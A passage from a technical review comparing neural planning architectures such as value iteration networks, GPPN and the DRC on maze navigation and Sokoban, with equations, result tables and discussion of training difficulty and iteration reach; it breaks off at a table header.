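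These faults matter more in mazes than among scattered obstacles. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, reproduced the near-perfect results of Tamar and colleagues on maps with scattered obstacles. But on fully visible 15×15 mazes, the VIN reached the goal in only 75.6% of trials, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points over three training runs. The learned penalties can therefore produce high scores on easy maps without matching value iteration.

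### A separate kernel for every cell

If the fixed kernel is the problem, a network whose kernels depend on the map should do better. Lee and colleagues built one, called Hyper-VIN, in which a second network takes the maze as input and predicts separate reward and transition kernels for each cell. The kernel for moving east can then be zero in cells with a wall to the east, so Hyper-VIN can represent exact value iteration on the true maze.

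They tested it on 15×15 mazes with 20 iterations, training each network seven times. In one version of the task the robot had four moves, and in the other it could only drive forward or turn by 90 degrees. The table gives the average percentage of starting states from which the network's path had optimal length, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Four moves | Drive and turn |
|---|---|---|
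| Hyper-VIN | 75.1 (11.4) | 77.6 (1.9) |
| VIN | 85.8 (6.6) | 97.8 (0.1) |
| Exact value iteration | 94.2 | 85.1 |

Exact value iteration does not reach 100%, presumably because 20 sweeps cannot bring value to cells more than 20 moves from the goal. In the driving task each turn takes a move, so more states are beyond that distance.

In the four-move mazes, Hyper-VIN scored 19 points below an algorithm that its own weights could have implemented. With seven runs, that gap is more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hyper-VIN's deficit against the ordinary VIN is only about two standard errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that such networks are very hard to optimise. An architecture's ability to represent value iteration is therefore weak evidence that training will find it. Training can still succeed on mazes with a different architecture, since Lee and colleagues'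 GPPN, which has no built-in backup, scored 98.9%.

On the driving task, the VIN beat exact value iteration by almost 13 points when both ran 20 iterations, so it cannot have been performing the same updates. Its kernels may have carried value one cell further at every iteration, even around corners, where the exact algorithm needs an extra sweep to turn. Lee and colleagues looked for an explanation in the learned weights and rewards but did not find one.

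Later work suggests that the difficulty lay in training, not in the idea of varying kernels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, trained a planner with a different kernel for each cell, but only after constraining each kernel's weights to be positive and sum to one.

### Letting the map block propagation

Hyper-VIN predicts 18 kernel weights for every channel at every cell. The Value Propagation Network (VProp) of Nardelli and colleagues predicts only three numbers per cell: a reward for entering it, a penalty for leaving it and a propagation factor between 0 and 1. The factor is a discount that varies across the map. A cell with a factor near 1 takes on its neighbours' values almost in full, while a cell with a factor near 0 takes on almost nothing and so has little to pass on. Because the entry reward and exit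 penalty are separate, VProp can make the goal terminal without cancelling a wall's entry penalty when the agent leaves the wall.

VProp can still represent a wall with either a low propagation factor or a penalty. Nardelli and colleagues argue that a network trained on maps of limited size may learn either one, and that the penalty fails on larger maps, where detours are longer. The derivation above supports this, since the required penalty grows with the length of the detour. If steps have zero reward and the discount is 0.9, the required penalty levels off at 0.9, but small training maps don't require a penalty that large. If every step has a negative reward and there is no discount, the required penalty grows without limit.

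Their second design, MVProp, removes the option of using penalties. Each cell *s* has a reward *r*, which is never negative, and a propagation factor *p* (no longer the wall penalty). The value starts at *r*, and each iteration applies

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max\Big(v(s),\;\max_{n}\big[r(s)+p(s)\,(v(n)-r(s))\big]\Big)$$

where *n* runs over the neighbouring cells. Suppose that *r* is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and that *p* is 0.9 on open ground and 0 in walls. An open cell then takes 0.9 times the value of its best neighbour, so at distance *d* from the goal its value becomes 0.9 to the power *d*. A wall cell stays at zero whatever surrounds it. The goal stays at 1, because no neighbour ever has a higher value. With these settings MVProp blocks at walls and stops at the goal, neither of which a VIN's shared kernels can do directly.

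Nardelli and colleagues trained all three designs by reinforcement learning, five times each, and report these average win rates.

| Map | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

VProp's results varied widely between runs, with a 90% confidence range of about 32 points either side of the average on the largest maps. Such variation would be expected if some runs learned to block propagation and others learned penalties, but win rates alone cannot confirm this. MVProp never failed, which fits the argument about penalties, though having fewer quantities to learn than a VIN may also have helped.

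### Learning which moves are available

Ishida and Henriques took a different approach, which Ishida develops further in the thesis. They first compared a VIN with ideal value iteration and found several mismatches besides the fixed kernel. The maximum at each cell includes illegal moves. The reward map attaches penalties to cells, so the network cannot penalise a particular move between two cells. And because rewards and values have separate kernels, the same channel could take its reward from the east and its future value from the west, which no single move could do.

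Their planner, the Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network (CALVIN), splits the transition model in two. A shared motion model $P(\delta\mid a)$ gives the probability that move *a* shifts the robot by an offset δ, and it is the same everywhere. An availability score $A(s,a)$, which the network predicts from the map, ranges from 0 for an impossible move to 1 for a possible one. For an ordinary move, the Q-value is then

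$$Q(s,a)=A(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{\delta}P(\delta\mid a)\,V(s+\delta)\Big]+\big(1-A(s,a)\big)R_F$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the move is possible, and $R_F$ is a learned reward for failure. On open ground $A$ is 1 and the formula is the usual Bellman backup. At a wall $A$ is 0 and the Q-value is $R_F$, so value on the far side does not affect it. A separate "done" move ends the run at the goal, and its Q-value includes no future value.

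In the sealed room, the goal behind the wall would not lead CALVIN to select a collision. CALVIN could still select one because failure ends the run. If $R_F$ were −0.5 and walking forever were worth −1, hitting the wall would have the higher value.

On the fully visible mazes, CALVIN reached the goal in 99.0% of trials and the VIN in 75.6%. CALVIN failed the test of legal moves against collisions in 1.6% of cells. Its advantage over the VIN was much larger in mazes that the robot could only partly see and had to explore. With a training loss that gave more weight to steps near the goal, CALVIN succeeded in 92.2% of trials in these mazes and the VIN in 1.7%.

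But CALVIN did not learn its transition model from the choice of moves alone. Ishida and Henriques added two training terms from the same expert routes, one that trains the motion model to predict where each move takes the robot and one that trains the availability scores to favour the expert's moves. In the partly visible mazes, success fell from 92.2% to 84.1% without the availability term and to 8.3% without the motion term. Training on correct moves was far from enough to produce a working planner, even with a designated place for the transition model. The learned kernels that Ishida plots for a simulated 3D maze look like sensible, slightly noisy forward motion, but that network was trained directly on motion.

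### Why values do not determine the transitions

A correct value map does not prove that a network has learned the correct transitions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) discusses this problem under its usual name, value equivalence. In a maze with one goal, a cell's optimal value depends only on its distance from that goal. If two cells are equally far from the goal, a model in which a move leads to the wrong one gives the same values as the true model.

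Adding goals removes the ambiguity, because two cells at equal distance from one goal are usually at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues use this to extract a transition model from a trained agent. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model until the Bellman equation holds for all the goals. Any part of the model that the goals don't determine depends on the initial guess. In a grid world of four connected rooms, one goal was enough to recover almost the whole model when moves were deterministic. They used four goals when the grid world had wind and twenty when it had random teleporting.

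One could collect similar data from a VIN by keeping the maze fixed and moving the goal. However, the method takes the rewards as given, and a VIN has two candidates, the true rewards and the learned ones. If the wall penalty is large enough and the episode ends at the goal, the Q-values of legal moves fit the true maze with its true rewards and an open grid with the learned penalties equally well. Only the Q-values of moves into walls differ between the two, and ordinary training examples constrain those least.

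The architecture of a freely trained network has no parts designated for rewards or transitions, but Taufeeque and colleagues found some components of a transition model in their Sokoban network.

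## Gated and general recurrent updates in place of the built-in backup

Some designs fall between a VIN and a freely trained network because they keep part of the VIN's structure. Lee and colleagues removed only the Bellman backup. Their gated path planning network (GPPN) still applies small shared kernels to a grid and still learns from an expert's moves. Guez and colleagues went further with Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a general-purpose network that learns from rewards and plays Sokoban, where the boxes move as well as the robot. If these networks plan as well as a VIN, planning does not need a built-in backup. They might still have learned the backup in training, and test scores are only weak evidence of whether they did.

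### The VIN as a recurrent network

At each step, a simple recurrent network multiplies its input and its previous state by weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinearity, such as a function that squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. To show that the VIN is a network of this kind, Lee and colleagues write its update at the cell $(x,y)$ as

$$V^{(k)}_{x,y}=\max_a\Big(W^R_a\,R_{[x,y,3]}+W^V_a\,V^{(k-1)}_{[x,y,3]}\Big)$$

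Here $R_{[x,y,3]}$ is the 3×3 patch of the reward map centred on the cell, and $V_{[x,y,3]}$ is the same patch of the value map. The reward map is the input, the value map is the state, and the maximum over channels is the nonlinearity.

The computation is the same as before, but this view suggests why VINs are hard to train. The gradient passes back through every repetition, and in a recurrent network without gates it can shrink or grow each time. If a VIN performed exact value iteration, the discount would make the gradient shrink. With a discount of 0.9, a cell 30 moves from the goal has a value of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, times the reward at the goal. Only about a twentieth of the error signal at that cell therefore reaches the weights that set the reward.

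### Replacing the maximum with gates

An LSTM's gates reduce this problem. When the forget gate is close to 1, the memory passes almost unchanged from one step to the next, and so does its gradient. GPPN uses an LSTM update in place of the maximum:

$$h^{(k)}_{x,y},\;c^{(k)}_{x,y}=\mathrm{LSTM}\Big(\sum_a\big(W^R_a\,R_{[x,y,F]}+W^h_a\,h^{(k-1)}_{[x,y,F]}\big),\;c^{(k-1)}_{x,y}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the cell's memory, $h$ is the part of that memory that other cells can read, and $F$ is the kernel size, which no longer has to be 3. GPPN sums the results, whereas a VIN takes the largest. The LSTM uses the sum to set its gates and candidate content, then updates the memory in the usual way.

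Like a VIN, GPPN applies local kernels at every cell and repeats the same update K times. It has no maximum over channels, and each cell holds two long vectors, $h$ and $c$, instead of a single value. Training determines what each entry of these vectors represents, and an entry may not represent anything on its own.

Gates also let GPPN keep plans out of walls without the large penalties that a VIN needs. A wall cell can store the fact that it is a wall and keep its output gate near zero, so it passes nothing on. This would have the same effect as a propagation factor of zero in MVProp, the planner of Nardelli and colleagues.

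The version that Lee and colleagues tested differs from the formula in two ways. It drops the reward map from the repeated update, so information about the maze can enter only through the starting state, and each cell must store its own part of the maze. It also merges all of a cell's inputs from its surroundings into one number before the LSTM update. A version with full gating did not give significantly different results.

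A cell can learn which way to move from a single number, although this limit may resemble a VIN's bottleneck. Suppose that each open cell outputs 0 until a signal from the goal reaches it and 1 afterwards, and that the kernel weights the northern, eastern, southern and western neighbours by 1, 2, 4 and 8. A weighted sum of 2 then means that the signal has reached only the eastern neighbour. The cell can store "east" in its memory, output 1 from then on and ignore all later input. Because the signal spreads at the same speed in all directions, the stored directions lead along shortest routes. Such a network would solve mazes perfectly without computing a value or a maximum. This example was constructed by hand, and a trained GPPN may work quite differently.

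### Results on mazes

Lee and colleagues used 150 hidden units per cell in GPPN and 600 channels in the VIN to give the two networks similar numbers of parameters. They trained both on 15×15 mazes for 30 passes through the data, or epochs, and chose the best iteration count and kernel size for each. The results below are the shares of starting cells in unseen mazes from which each network took a route of optimal length, with four possible moves.

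| Training mazes | VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% |

GPPN also learned faster. It needed 3 epochs to reach 90% on validation mazes and 5 to reach 95%, while the VIN needed 17 epochs to reach 90% and never reached 95%. On 28×28 mazes, GPPN scored 98.3% and the VIN 93.0%.

The VIN's results varied more between training runs than the GPPN's. After training on 100,000 mazes with 20 iterations, three VINs averaged 94.3% on validation mazes, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and three GPPNs averaged 99.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the seven-run comparison with Hyper-VIN, which used 25,000 mazes, the standard deviation was 6.6 points for the VIN and 0.2 for the GPPN. The VIN's score also often fluctuated between epochs, especially with larger kernels.

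GPPN was not always more robust than the VIN. In mazes with eight possible moves, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered GPPN's score by about 17 points and the VIN's by about 11.

### Whether the built-in backup helps

In the table, the VIN trails by 7.5 points with 10,000 mazes and by 2.6 with 100,000. Lee and colleagues had expected it to do relatively well with little data, because its structure already contains part of the solution. They suggest that either the built-in structure does not help a network generalise, or it does help but VINs are so hard to train that the benefit does not show.

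The trend depends on how one measures the gap. The VIN failed about four times as often as GPPN with 10,000 mazes and about 27 times as often with 100,000, so by this ratio GPPN's advantage grows with the data. Even 10,000 mazes is not a small training set, because each maze supplied the correct move for every open cell, giving roughly a million examples in total. Prior structure might still help with a few hundred mazes.

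The training scores favour the second explanation. The three VINs trained on 100,000 mazes averaged only 93.1% on those mazes, slightly below their score on new ones. They had not learned the training mazes, whereas a network that generalised badly would do well on its training mazes and worse on others. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in a 3D version built on the video game Doom, where each network first had to reconstruct the maze from screenshots. On the training mazes, the VIN reconstructed 99.9% of the layout correctly but found optimal routes from only 82.3% of states, compared with 99.4% for GPPN.

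Part of the shortfall could simply reflect how far value can spread in 20 iterations. Exact value iteration on the true maze also scored only 94.2% after 20 iterations, so a VIN that performed perfect one-cell backups would have done no better than these three. But 30 iterations would have reached more cells, and the VIN's test scores did not improve with the extra ten. The limit on distance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

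A third possibility is that the built-in backup suits mazes but the fixed transition kernels do not. Two later studies kept the maximum but changed other parts of the structure, and their networks performed much better than the original VIN.

In *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added the constraint that rotating or mirroring the map should rotate or mirror the chosen moves in the same way. Exact value iteration satisfies this constraint automatically. With 10,000 training maps of 15×15 cells, the ordinary VIN reached the goal in 67.0% of trials, GPPN in 96.4% and the symmetric VIN in 99.0%. On 50×50 maps, the symmetric VIN scored 86.2% and GPPN 91.8%. A symmetric version of GPPN beat both on every navigation task.

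The jump from 67% to 99% overstates the benefit of symmetry. The baseline is weak because Zhao and colleagues used 3×3 kernels and 30 iterations, and Lee and colleagues had also got only 71.2% optimal routes from a VIN with those settings. The symmetric VIN also stores eight numbers per cell instead of one. Zhao and colleagues report that this worked better than a single value, although they had expected the opposite, and they suspect that squeezing the state into one number creates an unnecessary bottleneck. The symmetric VIN therefore builds in symmetry but drops the ordinary VIN's restriction to one value per cell.

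The second study, by Wang and colleagues, uses a planner that has a separate transition kernel for each cell but keeps the maximum and the single value. Training adds a loss that compares the moves at intermediate layers with the expert's, but only at layers deep enough for value to have reached the robot from the goal. The success rates on 35×35 mazes were as follows.

| Shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Wang and colleagues' planner |
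|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 moves | 68.4% | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| 100 to 200 moves | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| 200 to 300 moves | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

GPPN's collapse on long routes may partly reflect the training data, in which short routes were far more common. But Wang and colleagues trained their own planner on the same data, and its results show that a built-in backup is not itself a handicap. When they gave it a VIN's fixed kernels, performance fell sharply, and when they removed the constraint that the weights in each kernel sum to one, training failed. So both of Lee and colleagues' explanations are partly right. The VIN's fixed transitions do not suit mazes, and a more accurate version of the same algorithm is very effective but needs special help in training, including the length of the shortest route for each training example. GPPN is trained without these lengths.

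### Faster than one-cell backups

In the seven-run comparison, GPPN found optimal routes from 98.9% of starting cells and exact value iteration from 94.2%, with 20 iterations each.

An exact algorithm can perform worse here only because it stopped early. Its success rate was also 94.2%, so it never reached the goal from the other 5.8% of cells, presumably because they were more than 20 moves away. Most or all of the neighbours of such a cell still have a value of zero, so the robot has no way to choose between moves.

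GPPN failed to find an optimal route from only 1.1% of cells. Even if all of these were distant cells, which make up 5.8% of the total, it must have found optimal routes from the other 4.7%, or about four in five of the distant cells. If GPPN performed one backup per iteration, moving value one step along the route each time, it would have had no information about the goal in those cells. It could have got some of them right by luck or by heading roughly towards the goal, which works fairly well in mazes that have lost many of their walls. It seems unlikely to have got four in five right this way, because a robot starting 25 moves away must make several correct choices before it comes within range.

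The comparison is evidence about the speed of the computation, but not about what is being computed. The scheme of stored directions described earlier also advances one cell per iteration, so it would have failed beyond 20 moves as well. GPPN, in turn, might still compute values if each iteration did the equivalent of several backups. The GPPNs in this comparison had kernels 11 cells wide, which reach five cells in each direction, so one iteration could in principle carry value several moves along a corridor.

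Even without wide kernels, a network can need fewer iterations than exact value iteration. With 3×3 kernels and 20 iterations, GPPN still scored 97.4% in the main experiments. A 3×3 patch includes the diagonal neighbours, which are two moves away for a robot that can move only north, east, south or west. A network can therefore cover a diagonal step in one iteration, while the exact algorithm needs two.

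GPPN also differed from value iteration when Zhao and colleagues ran it for more iterations than in training. They trained it on 15×15 maps with 30 iterations, then tested it on maps of up to 99×99 cells, raising the number of iterations to about 140 for the largest. GPPN tended to diverge, so its update evidently need not converge to a fixed point as repeated exact backups do. This does not show what GPPN was doing during its first 30 iterations.

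### The DRC

GPPN still has assumptions about the task built in, since it takes a map of walls and a goal and outputs a move for every cell. The DRC has far fewer. It takes an image of the game and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

A few convolution layers first encode the image as a grid. The encoded grid then passes through a stack of ConvLSTM layers, each with its own weights. One pass through the stack is a tick, and the network performs several ticks before each move, using the same weights every time. DRC(3,3), the version that most later studies examine, has three layers and three ticks, so information passes through nine layers in sequence per move. Each layer updates its memory by the usual LSTM rule. At layer *d* and tick *n*, for example, the forget gate is

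$$f^n_d=\sigma\big(W_1*x+W_2*h^n_{d-1}+W_3*h^{n-1}_d+b\big)$$

where $x$ is the encoded image, $h$ is a layer's output, ∗ is a convolution, *b* is a constant, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The three terms bring in the current image, the output of the layer below and the layer's own output from the previous tick. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick instead.

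With local kernels alone, information would travel slowly across the board, so Guez and colleagues added a shortcut called pool-and-inject. After each tick, the network takes the average and the maximum of every channel over the whole grid, combines them using learned weights, and copies the result to every cell as an extra input. This lets a change in one corner affect the opposite corner at the next tick. The pooled numbers do not include positions, so they can indicate that some box is stuck but not where it is, unless the network has encoded the position in some other way. Without the shortcut, the DRC learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

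The network carries its memory from one move to the next, whereas a VIN discards its value map after each move and starts again from zero.

The table sets the DRC's parts beside those of the two planners, with GPPN in the version that Lee and colleagues tested.

| | VIN | GPPN | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the map enters | Reward map, at every iteration | Starting state | Encoded image, at every layer and tick |
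| Stored per cell | 1 value | 150 outputs and 150 memory entries | 32 outputs and 32 memory entries in each of 3 layers |
| Update | Convolution, then maximum | Convolution, then LSTM | 3 ConvLSTM layers in sequence |
| Repetitions per move | K | K | 3 |
| Kept between moves | Nothing | Nothing | All outputs and memory |
| Source of the move | Q-values at the robot's cell | The state of each cell | The whole grid |

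The last row matters when looking for values in a DRC. A VIN's output layer reads only the robot's cell, so all relevant information about a distant goal has to reach that cell. A DRC's fully connected layer reads the whole grid at once, so a plan can stay spread across the board.

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by reinforcement learning. In Sokoban, the agent earned 10 for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 per step. The algorithm makes a move more probable if the reward that follows is higher than the network predicted. The DRC therefore learns to estimate a single value for the whole board, but training does not require it to compute a value for each cell.

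### The DRC against the VIN

Guez and colleagues trained both networks and a plain convolutional network (CNN) on navigation in a 32×32 grid and on Sokoban. They report these percentages of solved levels.

| | DRC(3,3) | VIN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 1 million steps | 30 | 80 | 3 |
| Navigation, 10 million steps | 99 | 97 | 90 |
| Sokoban, 20 million steps | 80 | 12 | 25 |
| Sokoban, 1 billion steps | 99 | 56 | 92 |

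The built-in backup clearly helped at first on the navigation task. After a million steps the VIN solved 80% of the maps and the DRC 30%, though the DRC caught up later. Lee and colleagues saw no such early lead for the VIN in their mazes, possibly because the tasks treat obstacles differently. In the navigation task, an agent that steps onto an obstacle gets a reward of -1 and the run ends. The VIN's structure suited this task unusually well because a negative reward at obstacles accurately describes its rules, whereas in a maze with solid walls it is only a workaround.

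The tuning did not disadvantage the VIN. Guez and colleagues tried 64 settings for it on the navigation task and 102 on Sokoban, and averaged the five best runs on each. For the DRC, they averaged five runs with fixed settings, which they had tuned on Sokoban.

#### Size

The DRC has 2.04 million parameters on Sokoban, compared with 62,506 for the VIN. The gap is wider on the navigation task, where the DRC has 4.35 million and the VIN 19,978. A large share of the DRC's parameters are probably in the layer that reads the whole grid. The one-layer DRC(1,1) has 289,920 fewer parameters than DRC(3,3), which implies about 145,000 in each ConvLSTM layer and 435,000 in all three. Those three layers alone are about seven times the size of the Sokoban VIN.

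Other networks in the same experiments suggest that size alone does not explain the results. A residual network, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, had 52.6 million parameters and solved 96% of the Sokoban levels, while the DRC solved 99%. A stack of ordinary LSTMs without a grid had 2.15 million parameters, slightly more than the DRC, and solved 74%. ATreeC, a network with a built-in search tree, was 52 times as large as the VIN and solved almost the same share of levels, 57%, although it also discarded the grid layout before planning. These comparisons do not show how a VIN with two million parameters would have performed.

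#### What counts as a state

Sokoban also does not fit the VIN's value map. In the navigation task a state is the robot's position, so a map with one value per cell covers every state. In Sokoban a state also includes the positions of the boxes. A robot and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways on an 8×8 board without inner walls, and exact value iteration would need a value for each, whereas a 10×10 value map holds only 100 values.

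The VIN can at best plan in a simplified version of the puzzle, such as how to reach a particular box while the others stay put, and plan again after each move. It also had no access to the robot's coordinates in Sokoban, so Guez and colleagues replaced them with a learned mask that weights the Q-values of all the cells. Its score of 56% is therefore poor evidence about value iteration itself. The plain CNN, which has no planning stage, solved 92%.

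The DRC also has far too little memory to store 38 million values separately, since DRC(3,3) holds 192 numbers per square, or 19,200 on the whole board. If it performs value iteration, it too must do so on a simplified problem, such as the route of a single box. Later studies by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues found that its activations store planned directions of movement square by square.

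#### Memory between moves

The DRC keeps its state between moves, so unlike a VIN, it can spread its planning over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, measured how much this helps. They trained Sokoban agents similar to the DRC, but with a single tick per move. Some agents kept their state between moves and others discarded it. With roughly equal computation per move, the agents that kept their state earned more reward at all three sizes tested. They also reached their best results with two to four layers, while at the largest size, the agents that discarded their state were still improving at 16 layers.

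The researchers also trained probes to read the agent's future movements from its activations. At the start of a level, a four-layer agent had a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. An agent can evidently continue a computation from one move to the next, whereas a memoryless network would have to finish it within a single move.

However, memory probably explains little of the gap between 99% and 56%. To select harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset before every move. This agent has one recurrent layer, one tick and no memory, so it hardly iterates, yet it solved about 95% of the ordinary levels, which are the ones used in the table above. A high score on these levels therefore does not require much step-by-step planning, and differences between the best networks' scores are weak evidence of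 how well each one plans.

#### Repetition

Value iteration repeats one operation, and Tamar and colleagues found that a VIN with shared weights did better than one with separate weights for each iteration. Repetition mattered less in the DRC. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and a single tick. On medium-difficulty levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly but finished ahead, with 94% against 91.5%. A single layer with nine ticks did worse than either on ordinary levels. This suggests that repeating one identical local update is not the easiest solution to learn in Sokoban, but it does not rule out an iterative algorithm, because both of the better networks still repeat their whole computation from move to move.

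A freely trained planner does not have to consist of ConvLSTMs either. In *Looped Actor*, a looped transformer solved substantially more Sokoban levels than a DRC(3,3) that has no memory between moves, while using about half as many parameters. In a transformer, information can pass directly between any two squares, so it does not have to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

### Extra time before the first move

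If the DRC improves its plan a little at each tick, more ticks should help. Guez and colleagues tested this on trained networks by forcing the agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while the network kept receiving the same image and updating its state. The share of medium-difficulty levels solved rose by about 5 percentage points. These levels test planning better than the ordinary ones because the memoryless DRC(1,1) had failed them in ten attempts. The LSTM without a grid did not improve.

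The same treatment would have no effect on a VIN, because a VIN computes its value map from scratch at each move. The equivalent would be to increase its iteration count.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 on a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters that they had trained themselves. Six extra steps, or 18 ticks, raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and levels with longer solutions gained more. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in the wrong place can make the level impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues are moderately confident that the extra time helps because the plan becomes long enough to avoid such mistakes.

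Value iteration would also benefit from extra time, since each sweep brings value to more distant cells. The slight drop in success rate beyond 16 extra steps fits value iteration less well, because additional sweeps of exact value iteration never increase the bound on the error. A learned approximation could still drift in this way, as GPPN does when it runs for too long. The benefit of extra time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve a level. This is evidence against a close resemblance to A\*, but only weak evidence against value iteration, which updates every state at each sweep and does not examine positions one by one.

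*Looped Actor* shows a similar pattern in a different network, a transformer that repeats its block until its move probabilities stop changing. In levels that it solved, the average number of repetitions rose from about 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. Probes predicted the next push of an optimal solution with 50% accuracy after one repetition and 75% after sixteen, but for the sixteenth push ahead, accuracy rose only from 27% to 30%. Predictions of the distant pushes thus stayed rough while those of the next push improved. If the network were working backwards from the finished puzzle, one might expect the last pushes to become clear early on.

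We cannot tell from these gains which procedure a network has learned. One network might spread values outward from the goal, another might spread stored directions, and a third might start with a rough route and correct it. In the example with the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8, the robot takes exactly the same routes as it would under value iteration, but the activations differ. The network in the example stores a direction that does not depend on distance from the goal, whereas a network running value iteration stores a number that falls with that distance.

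## Iterations, kernel size and how far information travels

When each update reads only nearby cells, the kernel size and the number of iterations limit how far information about the goal can travel before the network chooses a move. This limit depends on the architecture and not on the weights, so it applies to a VIN, a GPPN and any other network built only from small kernels.

### The reach of a local update

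A kernel of size F reads (F − 1)/2 cells in each direction. After one iteration, a cell can depend on inputs up to that distance away. Each further iteration adds the same distance, because the neighbours that a cell reads have themselves already read their neighbours. After K iterations,

$$\text{reach}=\frac{K(F-1)}{2}\ \text{cells}$$

Twenty iterations with 3×3 kernels reach 20 cells, and so do four iterations with 11×11 kernels. Layers before and after the loop extend this reach by a small fixed amount. Lee and colleagues count one extra 3×3 convolution, so a VIN that runs K iterations with 3×3 kernels reaches K + 1 cells.

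A cell's reach is a strict limit. If the goal moves between two places beyond that reach, nothing the network computes at that cell changes.

The formula measures distance ignoring walls and counts a diagonal step as one cell. By this measure, no two cells of a 15×15 maze are more than 14 cells apart, so 14 iterations with 3×3 kernels are enough for every cell to receive some information about the goal. But the route to the goal can be several times longer than that. Exact value iteration passes values along the route one move per sweep, so it needs about 60 sweeps for a 60-move route, even if the goal is just behind a wall.

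The distance over which a trained network carries usable information can be much shorter than its reach. With a discount of 0.9, the value 60 moves from the goal is 0.002 times the reward, and the values of neighbouring cells differ by about a tenth of that. The network must choose moves confidently based on these tiny differences.

Besides adding iterations, a designer can extend the reach by widening the kernels or shrinking the map. Tamar and colleagues tried shrinking the map in a hierarchical VIN, which first plans on a reduced copy and then refines the result at full size.

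### Varying the iterations and the kernel size

Lee and colleagues trained VINs and GPPNs on 15×15 mazes with every combination of five iteration counts and five kernel sizes. The table shows some of their results for four possible moves, as the percentage of starting cells from which the network took a shortest route.

| K | VIN, F = 3 | VIN, F = 5 | VIN, F = 11 | GPPN, F = 3 | GPPN, F = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
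| 5 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 97.7 |
| 15 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 85.5 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| 30 | 71.2 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |

With 3×3 kernels, both networks improve steadily from 5 to 20 iterations, as expected if reach limits their performance. At five iterations the reach is six cells, including the extra convolution. On average, only about 46% of the cells in a 15×15 grid lie within six cells of a randomly placed goal, yet both networks found optimal routes from more cells than that. This is possible because a network can sometimes choose the right move without information about the goal's position. If no goal is in range of a robot near the western edge, for example, the goal is probably to the east. Many of these mazes also have most of their walls removed, which makes a move in the goal's general direction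 more likely to be optimal.

Five iterations with 11×11 kernels can carry information 25 cells, which more than covers the maze. GPPN scored 93.0% with this setting, close to the VIN's best result of 93.9%, which took 20 iterations. Doubling GPPN's iterations to ten cut its failures from 7.0% to 2.3%, even though five iterations already covered the maze. The extra iterations must have helped the network use information it could already receive.

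Among settings with equal reach, those with more iterations also scored higher. A GPPN reaches 20 cells with 20 iterations of 3×3 kernels, ten of 5×5 or five of 9×9, and these settings scored 97.4%, 96.1% and 92.4% respectively. The same pattern held at reaches of 10 and 15 cells. Working out a winding route evidently takes several steps in sequence, and wider kernels only partly replace them.

The VIN gained nothing from 11×11 kernels. Its scores stayed between 85.5% and 87.6% at every iteration count, although its reach always covered the maze. Wide kernels can in principle perform several Bellman backups at once. For the sequence "east, east" with a discount of 0.9, a channel would need a transition weight of 0.81 two cells to the east, and reward weights of 1 on the nearer cell and 0.9 on the farther one. Without the nearer reward weight, value could jump over a thin wall without incurring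 the penalty. But each sequence of moves needs its own channel. There are 16 sequences of two moves and 1,024 of five, while these VINs had 600 channels. Only 324 of the five-move sequences never immediately reverse a move. Those would fit, but they would all have to be learned, with 242 weights per channel instead of 18.

The VIN's drop from 93.4% to 71.2% between 20 and 30 iterations is probably due to unstable training, since its results vary widely between runs. Reach cannot explain the drop because it increased, and extra sweeps of exact value iteration would not have hurt. In the mazes where the robot drives forward and turns, 30 iterations with 3×3 kernels gave the VIN its best score, 98.4%, so 30 iterations can work well. Training also became harder when the kernels and the number of iterations were both large. With 11×11 kernels in the driving mazes, the VIN's score fell from 87.9%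 at five iterations to 22.3% at 20, and at 30 its training diverged.

### Failing to train and failing to use depth

A single average score does not show whether a network learned nothing or learned only short routes. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports success by route length. The robot in its mazes drives and turns, and each turn counts as a move. The kernels are five cells wide, so each layer (one iteration of the loop) adds two cells of reach. The table shows some of the results on 25×25 mazes, including those for Highway VIN, the paper's own design.

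| Network | Layers | 1–60 moves | 60–130 moves | 130–230 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
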